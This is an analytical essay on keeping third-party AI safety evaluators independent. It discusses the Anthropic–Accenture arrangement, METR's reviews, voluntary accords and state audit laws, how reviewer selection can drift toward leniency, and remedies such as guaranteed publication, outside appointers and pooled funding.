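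Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and says they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for evaluations, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this arrangement with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, so it might meet Anthropic's requirements but not the letter's. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

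Signatories of the White House accord of September 2026 agreed to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have pointed to it when describing their programmes. But a company could choose its own auditor, keep the report private, replace the auditor the following year and still claim to have kept its promise under the accord. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have publicly promised not to drop an evaluator because of a bad verdict.

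State laws could give reviewers more security. A developer subject to an audit law, such as the one in Illinois, can't respond to a harsh audit by going without auditors. It could still hire a more lenient auditor, unless the law also controls who appoints and dismisses auditors. A registry of auditors like California's would help most if someone could remove auditors who softened their findings.

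By early December 2026, Anthropic's programme was further along than OpenAI's. In November, three weeks after Anthropic gave up its veto, METR published a review in which it doubted part of the company's conclusion. OpenAI's embedded assessors do not appear to have published anything yet, and Apollo's four-month period will run into 2027.

### Reviewers who want to be invited back

A reviewer who hopes to be invited back may soften a verdict, perhaps without noticing. METR's record is somewhat reassuring, since Anthropic gave it more access after METR's harshest review. METR is also useful to a developer only if people believe it, and few would believe a reviewer that approved everything. But a small organisation with staff to pay and no reputation to protect might still soften its verdicts.

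Reviews can become more lenient overall even if every reviewer gives an honest verdict. Suppose half of all reviewers are strict and reject 80% of borderline safety cases, while the other half are lenient and reject 20%. If a developer picks a reviewer at random each time, half its borderline cases will be rejected. But suppose it keeps any reviewer who approves a case and replaces any who rejects one with a new reviewer chosen at random. Lenient reviewers last longer, so they eventually do 80% of the reviews, and the rejection rate falls to 32%. The developer may sincerely believe that it was only looking for people who were easy to work with.

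A guaranteed right to publish would not reduce this drift, because strict reviewers would still lose their places even if every honest verdict appeared in full. It would, however, stop a developer from burying a particular review. If every evaluator insisted on that right as a standard term, a developer also couldn't punish METR by switching to an evaluator that accepted a veto.

An outside appointer, such as a regulator or a body like the one Brundage and colleagues propose, could address the drift directly by assigning reviewers to developers and deciding when to replace them. Anthropic already has a possible appointer in its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which thezvi urged to request an external review of the next risk report. But very few organisations can do this work at present, so an appointer might have only three or four to choose from, all of which know the developer well.

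Developers could also pay into a common fund for hiring reviewers, so that no reviewer's salary depends on the company under review. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Pooled funding would help a small commercial auditor most. It would help METR less, because METR has donors but still needs developers to share private test results. A contract guaranteeing METR access for a fixed period, regardless of its verdicts, would probably help it more than extra funding.

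None of these remedies would stop a developer from turning down a former reviewer for a job years later. A cooling-off period would give reviewers less reason to please a possible employer, since they couldn't join it straight after a review. But it would mostly burden junior reviewers, who are the most likely to want that job. A reviewer who spent a year on a developer's safety cases and then had to wait two more before applying there would lose three years of possible employment at that company, even if it held nothing against them.
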